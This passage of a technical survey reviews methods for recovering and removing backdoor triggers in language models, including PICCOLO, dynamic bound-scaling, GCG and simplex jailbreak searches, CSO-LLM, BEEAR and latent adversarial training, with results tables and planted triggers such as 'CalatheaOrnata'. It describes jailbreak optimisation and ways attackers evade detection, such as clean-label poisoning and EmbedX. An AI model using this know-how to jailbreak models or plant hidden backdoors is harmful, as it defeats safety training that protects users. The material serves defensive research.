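| Token | Embedding | Distance from $v$ | Cosine with $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tea" | (3, 0.3) | 2.02 | 0.995 |
| "dog" | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.63 | 0.80 |

Distance gives "dog" and cosine gives "tea", which points almost exactly the same way as $v$ but is three times as long. Stretching $v$ to $(3, 0)$ makes "tea" the nearest token by distance as well. To see why, write $v = c\hat v$, where $\hat v$ has length 1, and expand the squared distance:

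$$\lVert c\hat v - E_t\rVert^2 = c^2 - 2c\,\hat v\cdot E_t + \lVert E_t\rVert^2 .$$

When $c$ is close to zero, the last term determines the result, and the vector decodes to whichever token has the shortest embedding, regardless of direction. When $c$ is large, the middle term determines the result, which makes tokens with long embeddings more likely to be chosen. In the example, the decoded token changes from "dog" to "tea" at $c \approx 1.84$. The norm bound $\varepsilon$ can therefore change the decoded text even if it doesn't change the direction of $v$. Cosine decoding doesn't have this problem, and it suits models such as Llama better, because their first block normalises away the length of its input.

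The nearest token by either rule may not be the one that works best. In the two-dimensional search described earlier, the loss was $(3\delta_1 - 3)^2 + (\delta_2 - 4)^2$, which has its minimum at $(1, 4)$. A token at $(1.5, 4)$ is 0.5 away from the minimum and has a loss of 2.25. A token at $(1, 5)$ is twice as far away but has a loss of only 1, because the model is less sensitive in that direction. It therefore makes sense to try several nearby tokens at each position, though the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten candidates at each of five positions make 100,000 strings.

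Joining the decoded tokens into a string and tokenising that string may produce different tokens, because the tokeniser has its own rules for where to split text. The jailbreak search in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) deals with this by turning its chosen tokens into text and tokenising the text again.

Decoding can also return text that looks right but doesn't explain the behaviour. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that small changes to embeddings can alter a model's behaviour while nearest-token decoding still returns the original text. So if a vector decodes to "please", the behaviour may come from the word itself or from the small difference between the vector and the word's embedding. Only testing the typed word can show which, so a report on a decoded trigger should give the attack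 success rates of both the text and the optimised vectors.

### Blending tokens

Instead of converting the vectors at the end, a searcher can keep them close to real tokens throughout. Most methods of this kind optimise the weights $p_t$ of a blend of token embeddings, as described earlier:

$$v = \sum_{t=1}^{V} p_t E_t, \qquad p_t \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{V} p_t = 1 .$$

The allowed weight vectors form the probability simplex. Its corners are the one-hot vectors, which put all the weight on one token. The corresponding set in embedding space is the convex hull of the token embeddings, the smallest convex region that contains them all.

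The hull is stricter than a norm ball. If no embedding is longer than $R$, no blend is either, since

$$\Big\lVert \sum_t p_t E_t\Big\rVert \le \sum_t p_t\lVert E_t\rVert \le R ,$$

so the whole hull fits inside the ball of radius $R$. Suppose all embeddings are different and have length exactly 1. The ball of radius 1 then allows full-length vectors in every direction, while a blend reaches length 1 only if all its weight is on a single token. An even blend of 100 perpendicular embeddings has length 0.1.

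But the hull is still a solid region, and most of it is far from any token. If the origin lies inside it, there is a short blend pointing in each direction, and a model with RMS normalisation initially responds mainly to direction. Shen and colleagues found that optimising blends with an ordinary softmax gave many false results. The search reached extremely small losses on both backdoored and clean models, often by spreading small weights over the whole vocabulary. Even a constraint considerably tighter than a norm bound therefore allows trivial solutions, and the methods below differ mainly in how they push the blend towards a single token.

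### Whole words in PICCOLO

PICCOLO, from 2022, assigns its weights to 7,000 common English words instead of to tokens. The "immensity" model illustrates the problem with using tokens, because its tokenizer splits the trigger into "im", "men" and "sity". Liu and colleagues first tried GBDA, a 2021 method that optimises a separate blend of tokens at each position and adds random noise to make the blends more like single tokens. All three positions ended up with similar weights, and the top candidates were "im", "van" and "duty". Together these worked on 70% of sentences, and no combination of the ten best candidates at each position did better. The search did not link the choice of "men" in one position to the choice of "sity" in the next.

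PICCOLO gives each word a single weight, so raising the weight of "immensity" raises all three of its tokens at once, each in its own position. Every word $w$ has a fixed block $B_w$ of seven token embeddings, padded with a meaningless token if the word is shorter, and the model receives $\sum_w p_w B_w$. For BERT, whose embeddings have 768 coordinates, each block is a point in a space of 5,376 dimensions, and the blends fill the convex hull of 7,000 such points. This set is narrower than the one produced by seven independent blends, each of which could give the most weight to a token from a different word. PICCOLO parametrises the weights with smooth functions and delays the normalisation that makes them sum to one, so it needs no projection step. On one TrojAI test set, replacing word weights with token weights reduced PICCOLO's detection accuracy from 90.7% to 81.9%.

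PICCOLO doesn't try to recover the exact trigger, which Liu and colleagues thought unrealistic for long phrases. They describe a model with the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair of words from this trigger worked well, but the three words "discern belief commentator" did. However, "commentator" ranked only 330th in the list of words the search returned, and the top 330 words make about 36 million ordered triples.

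PICCOLO instead checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words. It trains a linear classifier to detect whether a given word is present from the model's internal summary of a sentence. It then measures how much each coordinate of that summary affects the suspected output. If the classifier's weights align closely enough with these effects, PICCOLO flags the model. The reasoning is that only a poisoned model has learned to base its answer on the presence of a trigger word. Across 3,839 models, most of them transformers, PICCOLO achieved an AUROC of around 0.9 in most settings, compared with 0.70 for GBDA. These were good results for 2022, but they measure how well PICCOLO detects poisoned models, and the list of likely words is only a by-product.

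### Lowering the temperature

Dynamic bound-scaling, the method of Shen and colleagues, uses blends of all the tokens in the vocabulary. It computes the weights from unrestricted scores $w_t$ with a softmax that has a temperature $\lambda$:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{w_t/\lambda}}{\sum_s e^{w_s/\lambda}} .$$

Every set of scores gives a valid blend, so this method doesn't need a projection either. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at temperature $\lambda = 2$, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the top token has 99.3% of the weight, so the blend is close to a single token. But starting at a low temperature doesn't work, because the loss has many steep local minima there and the search gets stuck on a token that hardly triggers anything.

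Shen and colleagues start with a high temperature $\lambda$, where the loss is smooth, and lower it gradually. At regular intervals, the search halves $\lambda$ if the loss is below a fixed limit. Otherwise, it multiplies $\lambda$ by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores. Repeated failures raise the temperature further. The search accepts a result only if every position has settled on one token and the loss is still below the limit.

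The resets rely on knowing roughly how low the loss should go, which is unknown in most optimisation problems. A planted trigger that works on nearly every prompt must have a very small loss, and because it consists of real tokens, this holds at any temperature. A search that stalls at a higher loss is therefore in a poor local minimum and can be reset. The method flagged too many clean models without the falling temperature and missed too many backdoored ones without the resets.

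In 2022, this method correctly classified between 90.5% and 95.4% of models as clean or backdoored on the test sets of three TrojAI rounds, which covered sentiment analysis, named entity recognition and question answering. The defender needed only 20 clean samples per model. When Shen and colleagues trained backdoored models to ignore the triggers they had found, the average attack success rate fell from above 95% to below 10% on each task. They also tested an attack designed to weaken the planted trigger's signal by stopping training once the loss on triggered examples fell below 1. Detection accuracy dropped to between 55% and 65%, but the trigger then worked only about half the time.

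A planted trigger must have a small loss, but other strings can have one too. In later tests, dynamic bound-scaling rarely returned the words the attacker had planted.

### Gradient descent on the simplex

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, optimise the weights $p$ themselves and project them back onto the simplex after each step. They wrote jailbreaks, so their search looks for a string that makes a model comply with a harmful request and not for a planted trigger. After the gradient step, the numbers $s_t$ may be negative or sum to something other than one. The nearest point on the simplex is

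$$p_t = \max(s_t - \psi,\ 0),$$

with $\psi$ chosen so that the weights sum to one. For $s = (0.9, 0.5, 0.1)$, $\psi$ is 0.2 and the result is $(0.7, 0.3, 0)$. The third token drops out completely, whereas a softmax would have left it a small share. Repeated over thousands of tokens, this keeps the blends sparse. *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (2025) uses a different update on the same set. It multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta g_t}$, where $g_t$ is the gradient for that weight, and divides by the total. Weights that start above zero stay above zero, so this update doesn't produce exact zeros.

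Geisler and colleagues add a projection that pushes blends towards the corners. It uses the Gini index,

$$G(p) = 1-\sum_t p_t^2 ,$$

which is 0 for a single token and $1 - 1/n$ for an even blend of $n$ tokens. To enforce a maximum, the method finds the even blend of all tokens that still have weight and, if $p$ is too close to it, moves $p$ directly away. Here $(0.7, 0.3, 0)$ has a Gini index of 0.42. With a maximum of 0.18, the projection doubles its distance from $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and gives $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$. A norm ball pulls vectors inwards, whereas this step pushes them outwards from the middle of the simplex. The permitted region shrinks towards the separate corners as the maximum falls, so it isn't convex. One application can miss the target when the outward move leaves the simplex, but repeating it over many steps eventually reaches it.

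After every step, the search also takes the token with the largest weight at each position, runs the model on those real tokens and keeps the best string so far. In one example on a Falcon model, the projections reduced the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to 10. The Gini projection may have contributed little, since it lowered the mean loss on one model only from 0.085 to 0.078, a difference smaller than the standard errors. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over GBDA to the choice of relaxation. They also report that the search sometimes took many steps to find a better string of real tokens, and that such strings are much harder to find than blends of tokens.

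### Gradients taken at real tokens

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain et al., 2023) introduced PEZ, which gives the model only real tokens as input. It projects each vector onto the embedding table, a finite set of points, so $k$ positions allow $V^k$ combinations. Ordinary projected gradient descent would get stuck on such a set. For example, if tokens lie at 0 and 1 in one dimension and each gradient step moves the vector by 0.2 towards 1, a vector starting at 0 would reach 0.2 and be projected back to 0 at every step.

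PEZ avoids this by keeping a continuous vector in the background. As *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) sets out, it computes the gradient at the nearest token but applies the step to the continuous vector:

$$v \leftarrow v - \eta\,\nabla L\big(\Pi_E(v)\big),$$

where $\Pi_E(v)$ is the token embedding closest to $v$. In the example, the background vector moves to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and from then on the model sees the token at 1. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes PEZ as a way to recover triggers, with one projected prompt repeated across every example in the batch.

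PEZ never evaluates the model in undefined regions of embedding space, so they can't mislead it. But a gradient only describes the effect of small changes, and the token PEZ switches to may be far away, where the loss has a different slope. Geisler and colleagues say that earlier gradient methods, including PEZ and GBDA, had negligible success at jailbreaking safety-trained models.

The usual alternative is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 jailbreak method that replaces tokens directly and has no continuous vector. If $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $j$, replacing token $a$ there with token $b$ changes the loss by approximately

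$$(E_b - E_a)\cdot g_j .$$

One backward pass gives this estimate for every token at every position. GCG shortlists promising replacements, runs the model on a random sample of them, keeps the best and repeats. Running the model on each candidate corrects for errors in the estimate but takes time. On the Vicuna model, with 256 candidates per step, GCG ran at 0.3 steps per second, compared with 28.2 for Geisler and colleagues' simplex method, which shared the hardware among 25 prompts at a time. After 60 seconds per prompt, the success rates were 83% for GCG, 87% for the simplex method and 40% for GBDA. Both leading methods find strings that work, which is enough for a jailbreak, but GCG has a poor record at finding planted triggers.

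### Recovering "Tell me seriously"

Most of these methods minimise a loss that natural words can also lower. For example, in *CSO-LLM*, Li and colleagues again planted "Tell me seriously" in a small film-review classifier, with "positive" as the target. They scored every token by how far it moved the model's answers towards "positive". The top three tokens were "Effective", "eficient" (a word fragment) and "adept", while "seriously" came 830th. The complete trigger worked on every test review but ranked 1,892nd among three-token strings, so even a perfect optimiser for this score would have returned the wrong text.

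Using the poisoned model's probabilities to ban positive words would probably remove the trigger as well, because the backdoor makes the model give "seriously" a probability of at least 98% of being positive.

Class subspace orthogonalization, the idea that gives *CSO-LLM* its name, looks at the route by which a candidate changes the answer. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activation at the last token of an inner layer for a review $x$. Adding a candidate $z$ to a negative review shifts this activation by $\phi(x \oplus z) - \phi(x)$. The penalty compares the shift with the direction from that review to a genuine positive review $x'$, averaged over all pairs:

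$$C(z) = \mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\cos\big(\phi(x\oplus z)-\phi(x),\ \phi(x')-\phi(x)\big).$$

A word like "magnificent" makes a negative review look more like a positive one inside the model, so its penalty is high. The planted trigger changes the answer without doing this, and its average cosine is close to zero or slightly negative. The search minimises

$$J(z) = M(z) + \lambda\, C(z),$$

where $M(z)$ is the average probability of the correct class minus that of the target class. With $\lambda = 50$, "seriously" rose from 830th to 2nd, and "Effective" fell from 1st to 2,354th. The printed scores don't fully match the printed ranks ("Handy" has a lower $J$ than "infectious" but a worse rank), so the exact positions are doubtful, though such a large change is unlikely to be a slip.

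*Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, a 2025 predecessor, used a cruder penalty that compared the activation of the candidate alone with those of reviews in the target class. It also needed a list of banned words, with 3,088 for "positive". Li and colleagues printed three-token results for two models. "Tell me seriously" ranked first in one, followed by "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously", and second in the other, behind "Overall some treat".

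*CSO-LLM* extends the test from one small model to four, ranging from Flan-T5-small to Qwen3-4B, and uses film reviews and Yahoo questions in seven categories. The triggers are "Tell me seriously" and the rare token "mb", and each setting has ten backdoored models. Li and colleagues count how many planted tokens appear in the top string each method returns. The table sums these counts over all combinations of model and dataset except Flan-T5-large on Yahoo.

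| Method | "Tell me seriously" (660 tokens) | "mb" (220 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| CSO, search over tokens | 602 | 215 |
| The same search without the penalty | 86 | 138 |
| UAT | 104 | 77 |
| PICCOLO | 40 | – |
| Dynamic bound-scaling | 25 | 11 |
| GBDA | 10 | 3 |

UAT is a 2019 method that chooses tokens with the same linear estimate as GCG. PICCOLO could not have found "mb", which isn't in its word list. The penalty accounts for most of the difference on the phrase, since the same search found 91% of the tokens with it and 13% without it. How the penalty measures direction also matters. On Qwen3-4B and the Yahoo questions, the search found 55 of 60 tokens when the penalty compared the shift with $\phi(x') - \phi(x)$, and 22 when it compared the shift with $\phi(x')$.

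The totals are best treated as approximate. For "Tell me seriously" on Qwen3-4B, three rows of results are identical for film reviews and Yahoo questions, which may be a copying error. The token counts also don't show how many complete triggers the search returned, or whether the words were in the right order. Li and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves with some changed settings, including a PICCOLO trigger length of three instead of seven, and PICCOLO was never meant to return exact triggers. Even so, the gap between 602 and 40 is too large for these problems to explain.

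PICCOLO could often tell that a film-review model had a backdoor without finding the trigger. It identified 195 of 280 backdoored film-review models, but only 44 of 200 Yahoo models. Both versions of CSO did better on each dataset, with the token search slightly ahead of the free-vector search. Li and colleagues don't decode the vectors from the free-vector search, so we can't tell from its good detection rate whether decoding them would recover the trigger.

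Searching over tokens is much slower than searching over free vectors because, for each suspected class, extending the 20 best candidates to three tokens takes about 101 times as long as one sweep of single tokens. Li and colleagues saved time on the Qwen models by searching only about 58,000 English tokens, assuming that an attacker would avoid foreign words in an English task. To choose $\lambda$ and the inner layer without a clean reference model, they planted a known backdoor, "nb cf", in copies of the suspect model and checked which settings found it.

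An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger that resembles the target class. With "magnificent" as the trigger, the token search still detected all ten models, but with "fabulous magnificent" it detected none. However, ordinary use is more likely to expose such a backdoor, because 20 other positive words triggered it in those models with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in the "Tell me seriously" models.

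The method also needs a fixed set of one-token answers and clean examples of each. Li and colleagues expect it to extend to longer answers from a fixed list. They call models that write arbitrary text the most challenging version of the problem and leave them to future work.

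## Searching at inner layers instead of the input

A searcher who doesn't need readable text can skip the token embeddings and optimise a vector added to the activations at an inner layer. This optimisation is easier, and the searcher doesn't have to guess the trigger's length or position. But there may be no prompt that produces those activations, so the searcher can find a hidden behaviour without finding its trigger. Researchers have mostly used such searches to remove backdoors. Qin and colleagues also tried to work out the trigger from the vector, but succeeded only on simple test models.

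### Input vectors and inner vectors

Cut the model at some layer into two parts. The function $f$ turns the prompt into activations at that layer, and $g$ turns those activations into the output. Suppose the prompt $x$ contains a few placeholder tokens where a trigger could go. An input search replaces their embeddings with free vectors $v$, while an inner search leaves the prompt alone and adds $\delta$ to the activations. For a single prompt, if $\delta$ may change every position and has no norm bound,

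$$\min_{\delta} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta)\big) \;\le\; \min_{v} L\big(g(f(x,v))\big).$$

The inner-layer perturbation $\delta = f(x,v)-f(x)$ reproduces whatever the input vector $v$ does, but most inner-layer perturbations have no matching input vector. In Llama-2-7B, one free input vector has 4,096 coordinates, whereas the activations of a 20-token prompt at one layer have 81,920. Input vectors can therefore produce only a small subset of the possible activations, and text can produce even fewer.

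Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that real inputs can't produce every inner state. They count this as an advantage, because a search over inner states may set off a failure for which nobody has found an input. It is a drawback for someone who wants the trigger itself. At the last layer, for example, a searcher can usually make a model output a particular token by adding a long enough multiple of that token's row in the output matrix. This works on clean models too, so it gives no information about a trigger. At earlier layers the added vector passes through more of the model's computation, but it can still enter after the point where the model detects the trigger.

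The inequality applies to one prompt at a time. As with steering vectors, a single $\delta$ can work on all prompts only if the trigger causes roughly the same shift on each one.

### BEEAR

Zeng and colleagues looked for such a shift in six backdoored models. They ran prompts with and without the trigger, took the activations at layer 9 of 32, and plotted them using principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions in which the data vary most. Within each model, the trigger moved the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. They concluded that adding one shared vector approximates a backdoor well, and built their defence, BEEAR, on that idea.

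The plots compare prompts within one model, so they don't show whether two different triggers have similar effects. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. They trained models with two backdoors each, both of which made the model comply with harmful requests. For each trigger, they averaged the shift it caused at the last token over 50 prompts, then computed the cosine similarity between the two averages. From the middle layers onwards, it was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind, such as two nonsense words, and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds, such as a nonsense word and a writing style. It varied much more in the lower layers. This pattern would fit a model that recognises each trigger separately and then produces the harmful answer in a shared way. However, Iwahana and colleagues warn that part of the similarity may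 come from the similar outputs.

BEEAR alternates between two loops. The inner loop looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the model comply with $N$ harmful requests $x^i$:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(L\big(g(f(x^i)+\delta),\, y_h^i\big) - L\big(g(f(x^i)+\delta),\, y_s^i\big)\Big).$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy, $y_s$ is the model's normal refusal, and $y_h$ is the unwanted response, which for most of the test models is just the token "Sure". The perturbation is five vectors, which BEEAR adds to the last five token positions at layer 9. By then attention has had several layers to carry a trigger's effect from anywhere in the prompt to the end, so the trigger's position matters much less.

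The outer loop fine-tunes the model to refuse even with $\delta^*$ in place. It also trains on ordinary prompts, without the perturbation, to preserve the model's usefulness. Zeng and colleagues repeat the two loops until the score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, stops changing.

The published inner loop starts $\delta$ at zero and takes a fixed number of gradient steps, with no norm bound or projection. The second term of its objective could make this a problem, because it keeps rewarding a lower probability of refusal even when a refusal is already very unlikely. Zeng and colleagues say they take enough steps for $\delta$ to converge, but only the number and size of the steps limit how large $\delta$ can get.

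BEEAR's ablations don't vary the norm either, so the paper gives no evidence about how tight a norm bound should be. One ablation varies the "length" of the perturbation, meaning the number of token positions, and five to nine positions worked for all eight test models. Another varies the layer, and layers 9 to 12 were the most dependable.

The table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, with the trigger present. For the first seven models, an attack counts as successful if the model's answer to a harmful request contains no refusal phrase. For the last model, the rate is the share of programming tasks for which it wrote insecure code.

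| Model and how it got the backdoor | Trigger | Before | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuning | 12 tokens at the end | 90.8 | 5.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuning | 2 tokens at the end | 88.3 | 9.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuning | 12 tokens at the start | 90.0 | 8.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuning | 2 tokens at the start | 85.0 | 7.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuning | 60-token paragraph at both ends | 82.5 | 0.0 |
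| Llama-2-7B, poisoned human feedback | "CalatheaOrnata" | 99.2 | 0.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, poisoned human feedback | another 8-token string | 95.0 | 2.5 |
| Mistral-7B, sleeper-agent data | "Current year: 2024" | 47.1 | 0.0 |

In the abstract, Zeng and colleagues report that the attack success rate fell from over 95% to under 1% for backdoors planted through human feedback. By this measure, only the "CalatheaOrnata" model shows such a fall. With GPT-4 as the judge, the rates for both models backdoored through human feedback fell to 0.8%, from 95.0% and 91.7%. For the four models with short triggers at one end of the prompt, the attack success rate after BEEAR was still between 5% and 9%.

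The fall from 47% to 0% means that insecure programs went from 8 out of 17 to none. A model that still wrote insecure code for one task in ten would pass all 17 tests about 17% of the time. For this model, Zeng and colleagues took their 1,000 examples of unwanted behaviour from a held-out part of the sleeper-agent dataset used to plant the backdoor. A defender with that much of the attacker's data has a far easier task than one who only has the word "Sure".

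MT-Bench scores rose slightly for every model after BEEAR. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the attacks may have damaged the models. One attacked model went from 3.62 to 4.23, while the original Llama chat model scores 6.37.

The BEEAR paper also compares its method with a search at the input, which used Greedy Coordinate Gradient to find 12 real tokens at the end of the prompt. When the planted trigger had the same length and position, the two defenses did about equally well. Attack success was 6.6% after the input search and 5.0% after BEEAR, but the input search took 22.7 hours and BEEAR took 0.1. When the planted trigger was at the start, attack success was 79.2% after the input search and 8.3% after BEEAR. This is good evidence that BEEAR doesn't need the trigger's position. It is weaker evidence that searching at inner layers is faster, because the input search chose among real tokens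 while BEEAR adjusted free vectors. A search over free vectors at the input would also have been fast.

A defender who finds $\delta^*$ with BEEAR still can't tell whether the model had a backdoor, because clean chat models can also comply with harmful requests when someone adds the right vector. Zeng and colleagues accept this and recommend running BEEAR on every model before release.

### Later tests of BEEAR

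BEEAR has performed less well in other researchers' tests. Iwahana and colleagues ran it on backdoored copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared it with plain fine-tuning on refusals, which involves no search. Each cell gives the attack success rate in per cent, then the MT-Bench score.

| Trigger | No defence | Refusal fine-tuning | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense string | 83.8 / 5.30 | 57.6 / 5.40 | 8.1 / 1.59 |
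| Shakespearean style | 92.9 / 5.21 | 87.9 / 5.44 | 58.6 / 4.74 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8 / 5.04 | 24.2 / 5.32 | 16.2 / 4.56 |

BEEAR lowered attack success more than refusal training did for all three triggers, so the search contributes something. But it also ruined the model when the trigger was the nonsense string, and it beat refusal training by only eight prompts out of 99 when the trigger was sentence structure.

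Iwahana and colleagues' own defence uses the similarity between backdoors without searching for a vector. They plant a second, dummy backdoor with a trigger they choose, then train the model to behave normally when it sees that trigger. This reduced the unknown backdoors to between 1% and 7.1% on the same models, without lowering MT-Bench scores. The defender still has to know the unknown backdoor's behaviour. When the dummy backdoor prefixed answers with an insult and the unknown one made the model comply with harmful requests, removing the dummy didn't reliably remove the other.

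How well BEEAR works also depends heavily on how the attacker poisons the data. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to examples and changes their labels to the target. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target label. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), a different group from BEEAR's developers, tested it against both kinds on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*. After BEEAR, the average attack success rate was 17.3% for dirty-label backdoors and about 90% for clean-label ones, hardly lower than with no defence.

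Zeng, Niu and colleagues looked for the reason using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into parts called features. They ran a clean and a poisoned model on prompts with and without the trigger, then sorted the 60 features that contributed most to the change in output by when they were active. In a dirty-label backdoor with a rare word as its trigger, 35 of the 60 were active mainly when the poisoned model read a triggered prompt. One had an average activation of 14.1 in that case and no more than 0.5 in the other three combinations of model and prompt. The matching clean-label backdoor had only 10 such features, and 26 were features that the model also used for ordinary prompts. They argue that this difference explains why defences that work on one kind of backdoor fail on the other.

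This explanation is plausible, since a backdoor that shares features with normal behaviour should be harder to remove without affecting that behaviour. In support of it, resetting suspicious features to reference values made most of the backdoors much weaker. Attack success was then no higher than 10.8% in the majority of dirty-label settings, and no higher than 15.4% in the majority of clean-label ones. This shows that the features contribute to the backdoors, but not that they are why BEEAR fails. Identifying the suspicious features requires the trigger and a clean model, so an auditor couldn't use this method to look for an unknown backdoor.

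The two sets of test results also differ. On the same Llama model, with harmful requests and a style trigger, Zeng, Niu and colleagues report 22.4% attack success after BEEAR, while Iwahana and colleagues report 58.6%. For CROW, a different defence, they report 16.8% and 90.9% respectively. The style triggers and poisoned data weren't identical, but the gaps are so large that neither set of results is a dependable estimate for a new model.

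*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports another test, in which BEEAR worked consistently on Qwen models but unevenly on Llama models. The paper suggests this is because a model that doesn't refuse reliably gives the search a poor reference for safe behaviour. It also cites EmbedX, an attack that limits how far the trigger shifts the model's internal representations. BEEAR was almost useless against EmbedX in the original EmbedX experiments.

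### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is similar to BEEAR, but it does use a norm bound. Casper and colleagues train a model to give the right answer $y_i$ while an adversary perturbs its activations:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Projected gradient descent finds a separate $\delta_i$ for each training example, whereas BEEAR searches for a single $\delta$ that works on every prompt. Because the adversary doesn't target a particular wrong answer, the defender doesn't need to guess the hidden behaviour.

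Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range found in the current batch, to keep them out of irrelevant regions. They tried a normalised distance as well, because some neurons vary much more than others. This distance is similar to but simpler than the Mahalanobis limit described earlier, and it made no clear difference to the results. They found the size of the bound hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

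In their text experiments, they compared LAT with adversarial training on the token embeddings. Both methods use free vectors and a norm bound, so this compares inner layers with the input more fairly than the BEEAR paper does, although it tests how well each method removes a backdoor, not how well it finds one. They planted eight keyword triggers in Llama-2-7B-Chat, each of which made the model produce a nonsense string, then fine-tuned it on clean text while perturbing either the embeddings or layer 4. Perturbing layer 4 gave the better trade-off between forgetting the backdoors and preserving ordinary performance on one dataset, but perturbing the embeddings did better on the other, with the same eight triggers. In some runs, both methods and random perturbations entrenched the backdoors more deeply.

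The results for image classifiers were better. LAT improved the trade-off 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did when the trigger was a small patch, but only 1.5% more when it was a natural feature of the image. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) summarises the work as showing significantly better robustness to backdoors, which is fair for the image patches but too strong for text generation.

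Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a target. Instead of only avoiding the right answer, the perturbation has to produce an unwanted one, $\tilde y_i$:

$$\delta_i^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, \tilde y_i\big).$$

The search perturbed only the prompt's positions, at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, with a separate L2 bound at each layer. The bounds were chosen by trying several sizes.

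For their backdoor test, Sheshadri and colleagues used five Llama-2-7B models that other researchers had backdoored through poisoned human feedback, including the "CalatheaOrnata" model from the BEEAR paper. They assumed the defender knows only roughly what the hidden behaviour is, so they used a separate collection of harmful text as the target. The baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. The table covers the four triggers with complete results and gives the average score from a reward model that rates safe answers higher. The last column shows the score without the trigger after DPO with LAT.

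| Trigger | Original model | DPO | DPO with LAT | Trigger absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone left most of the backdoors largely in place. Adding LAT raised every score considerably, and accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. With LAT, the scores with the trigger were still 1.1 to 3.9 points below those without it, so LAT probably weakened the backdoors without removing them completely, most clearly for "ILoveAppleJuice". On the "CalatheaOrnata" model, LAT reached 2.43 when the defender had a rough reconstruction of the trigger. BEEAR reached 2.71 on the same model without a reconstruction, though on different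 prompts.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem of sleeper agents, which are models with backdoors that survive safety training. Their evidence for this is narrow because it comes from five keyword triggers that all switch off refusals, while some sleeper agents write insecure code instead.

Neither LAT paper tries to turn the perturbations into triggers. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that a perturbation shared by all prompts might be easier to interpret than one per example. A trigger search also needs a shared perturbation.

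### Reading a vector through sparse autoencoder features

Qin and colleagues tried to recover a trigger from a vector. They assumed that the auditor knows the hidden response and that the trigger is a concept, not an arbitrary string. A model that responds to a concept probably represents it internally, so the search can look for that representation.

To read their vectors, they used sparse autoencoders that other researchers had already trained on Llama 3.1 8B. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as

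$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a fixed direction called a feature, and only a few of the weights $z_i$ are non-zero. Another language model writes a short label for each feature based on the texts that activate it. If the vector that produces the hidden response points towards a feature with the label "fruit", the trigger may have something to do with fruit.

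Three of their methods used the known response as a target:

- SAE-Attribution doesn't optimise anything. It averages the gradient of the response's cross-entropy over the prompt's tokens and over several harmless prompts, and then ranks the features by how well they line up with it. The result estimates how much a small amount of each feature would help, much as Greedy Coordinate Gradient does for tokens.
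- Supervised MELBO optimises a steering vector to produce the response and compares the result with the features afterwards.
- Supervised SAE-MELBO optimises the weights $z_i$ instead, so the vector is a sum of features from the start. A penalty keeps most of the weights at or near zero.

When the target was the response, Qin and colleagues found a length penalty easier to optimise than MELBO's fixed length. They don't explain why, but the difference in losses may be the reason. MELBO's original objective, the change at a later layer, rewards longer vectors, so it needs a firm limit. Cross-entropy stops rewarding extra length once the response is nearly certain, so a mild penalty is enough. Qin and colleagues tuned these settings by hand and found them particularly sensitive.

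They built three test models, each of which gave a fixed answer when its trigger was present. The last two columns show how often the answer appeared on 100 held-out prompts of each kind.

| Model | Trigger | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | anything related to fruit | 1% | 91% |
| Snow and fruit | fruit and snow sports together | 1% | 96% |
| Astrology | astrology and prophetic language together | 0% | 91% |

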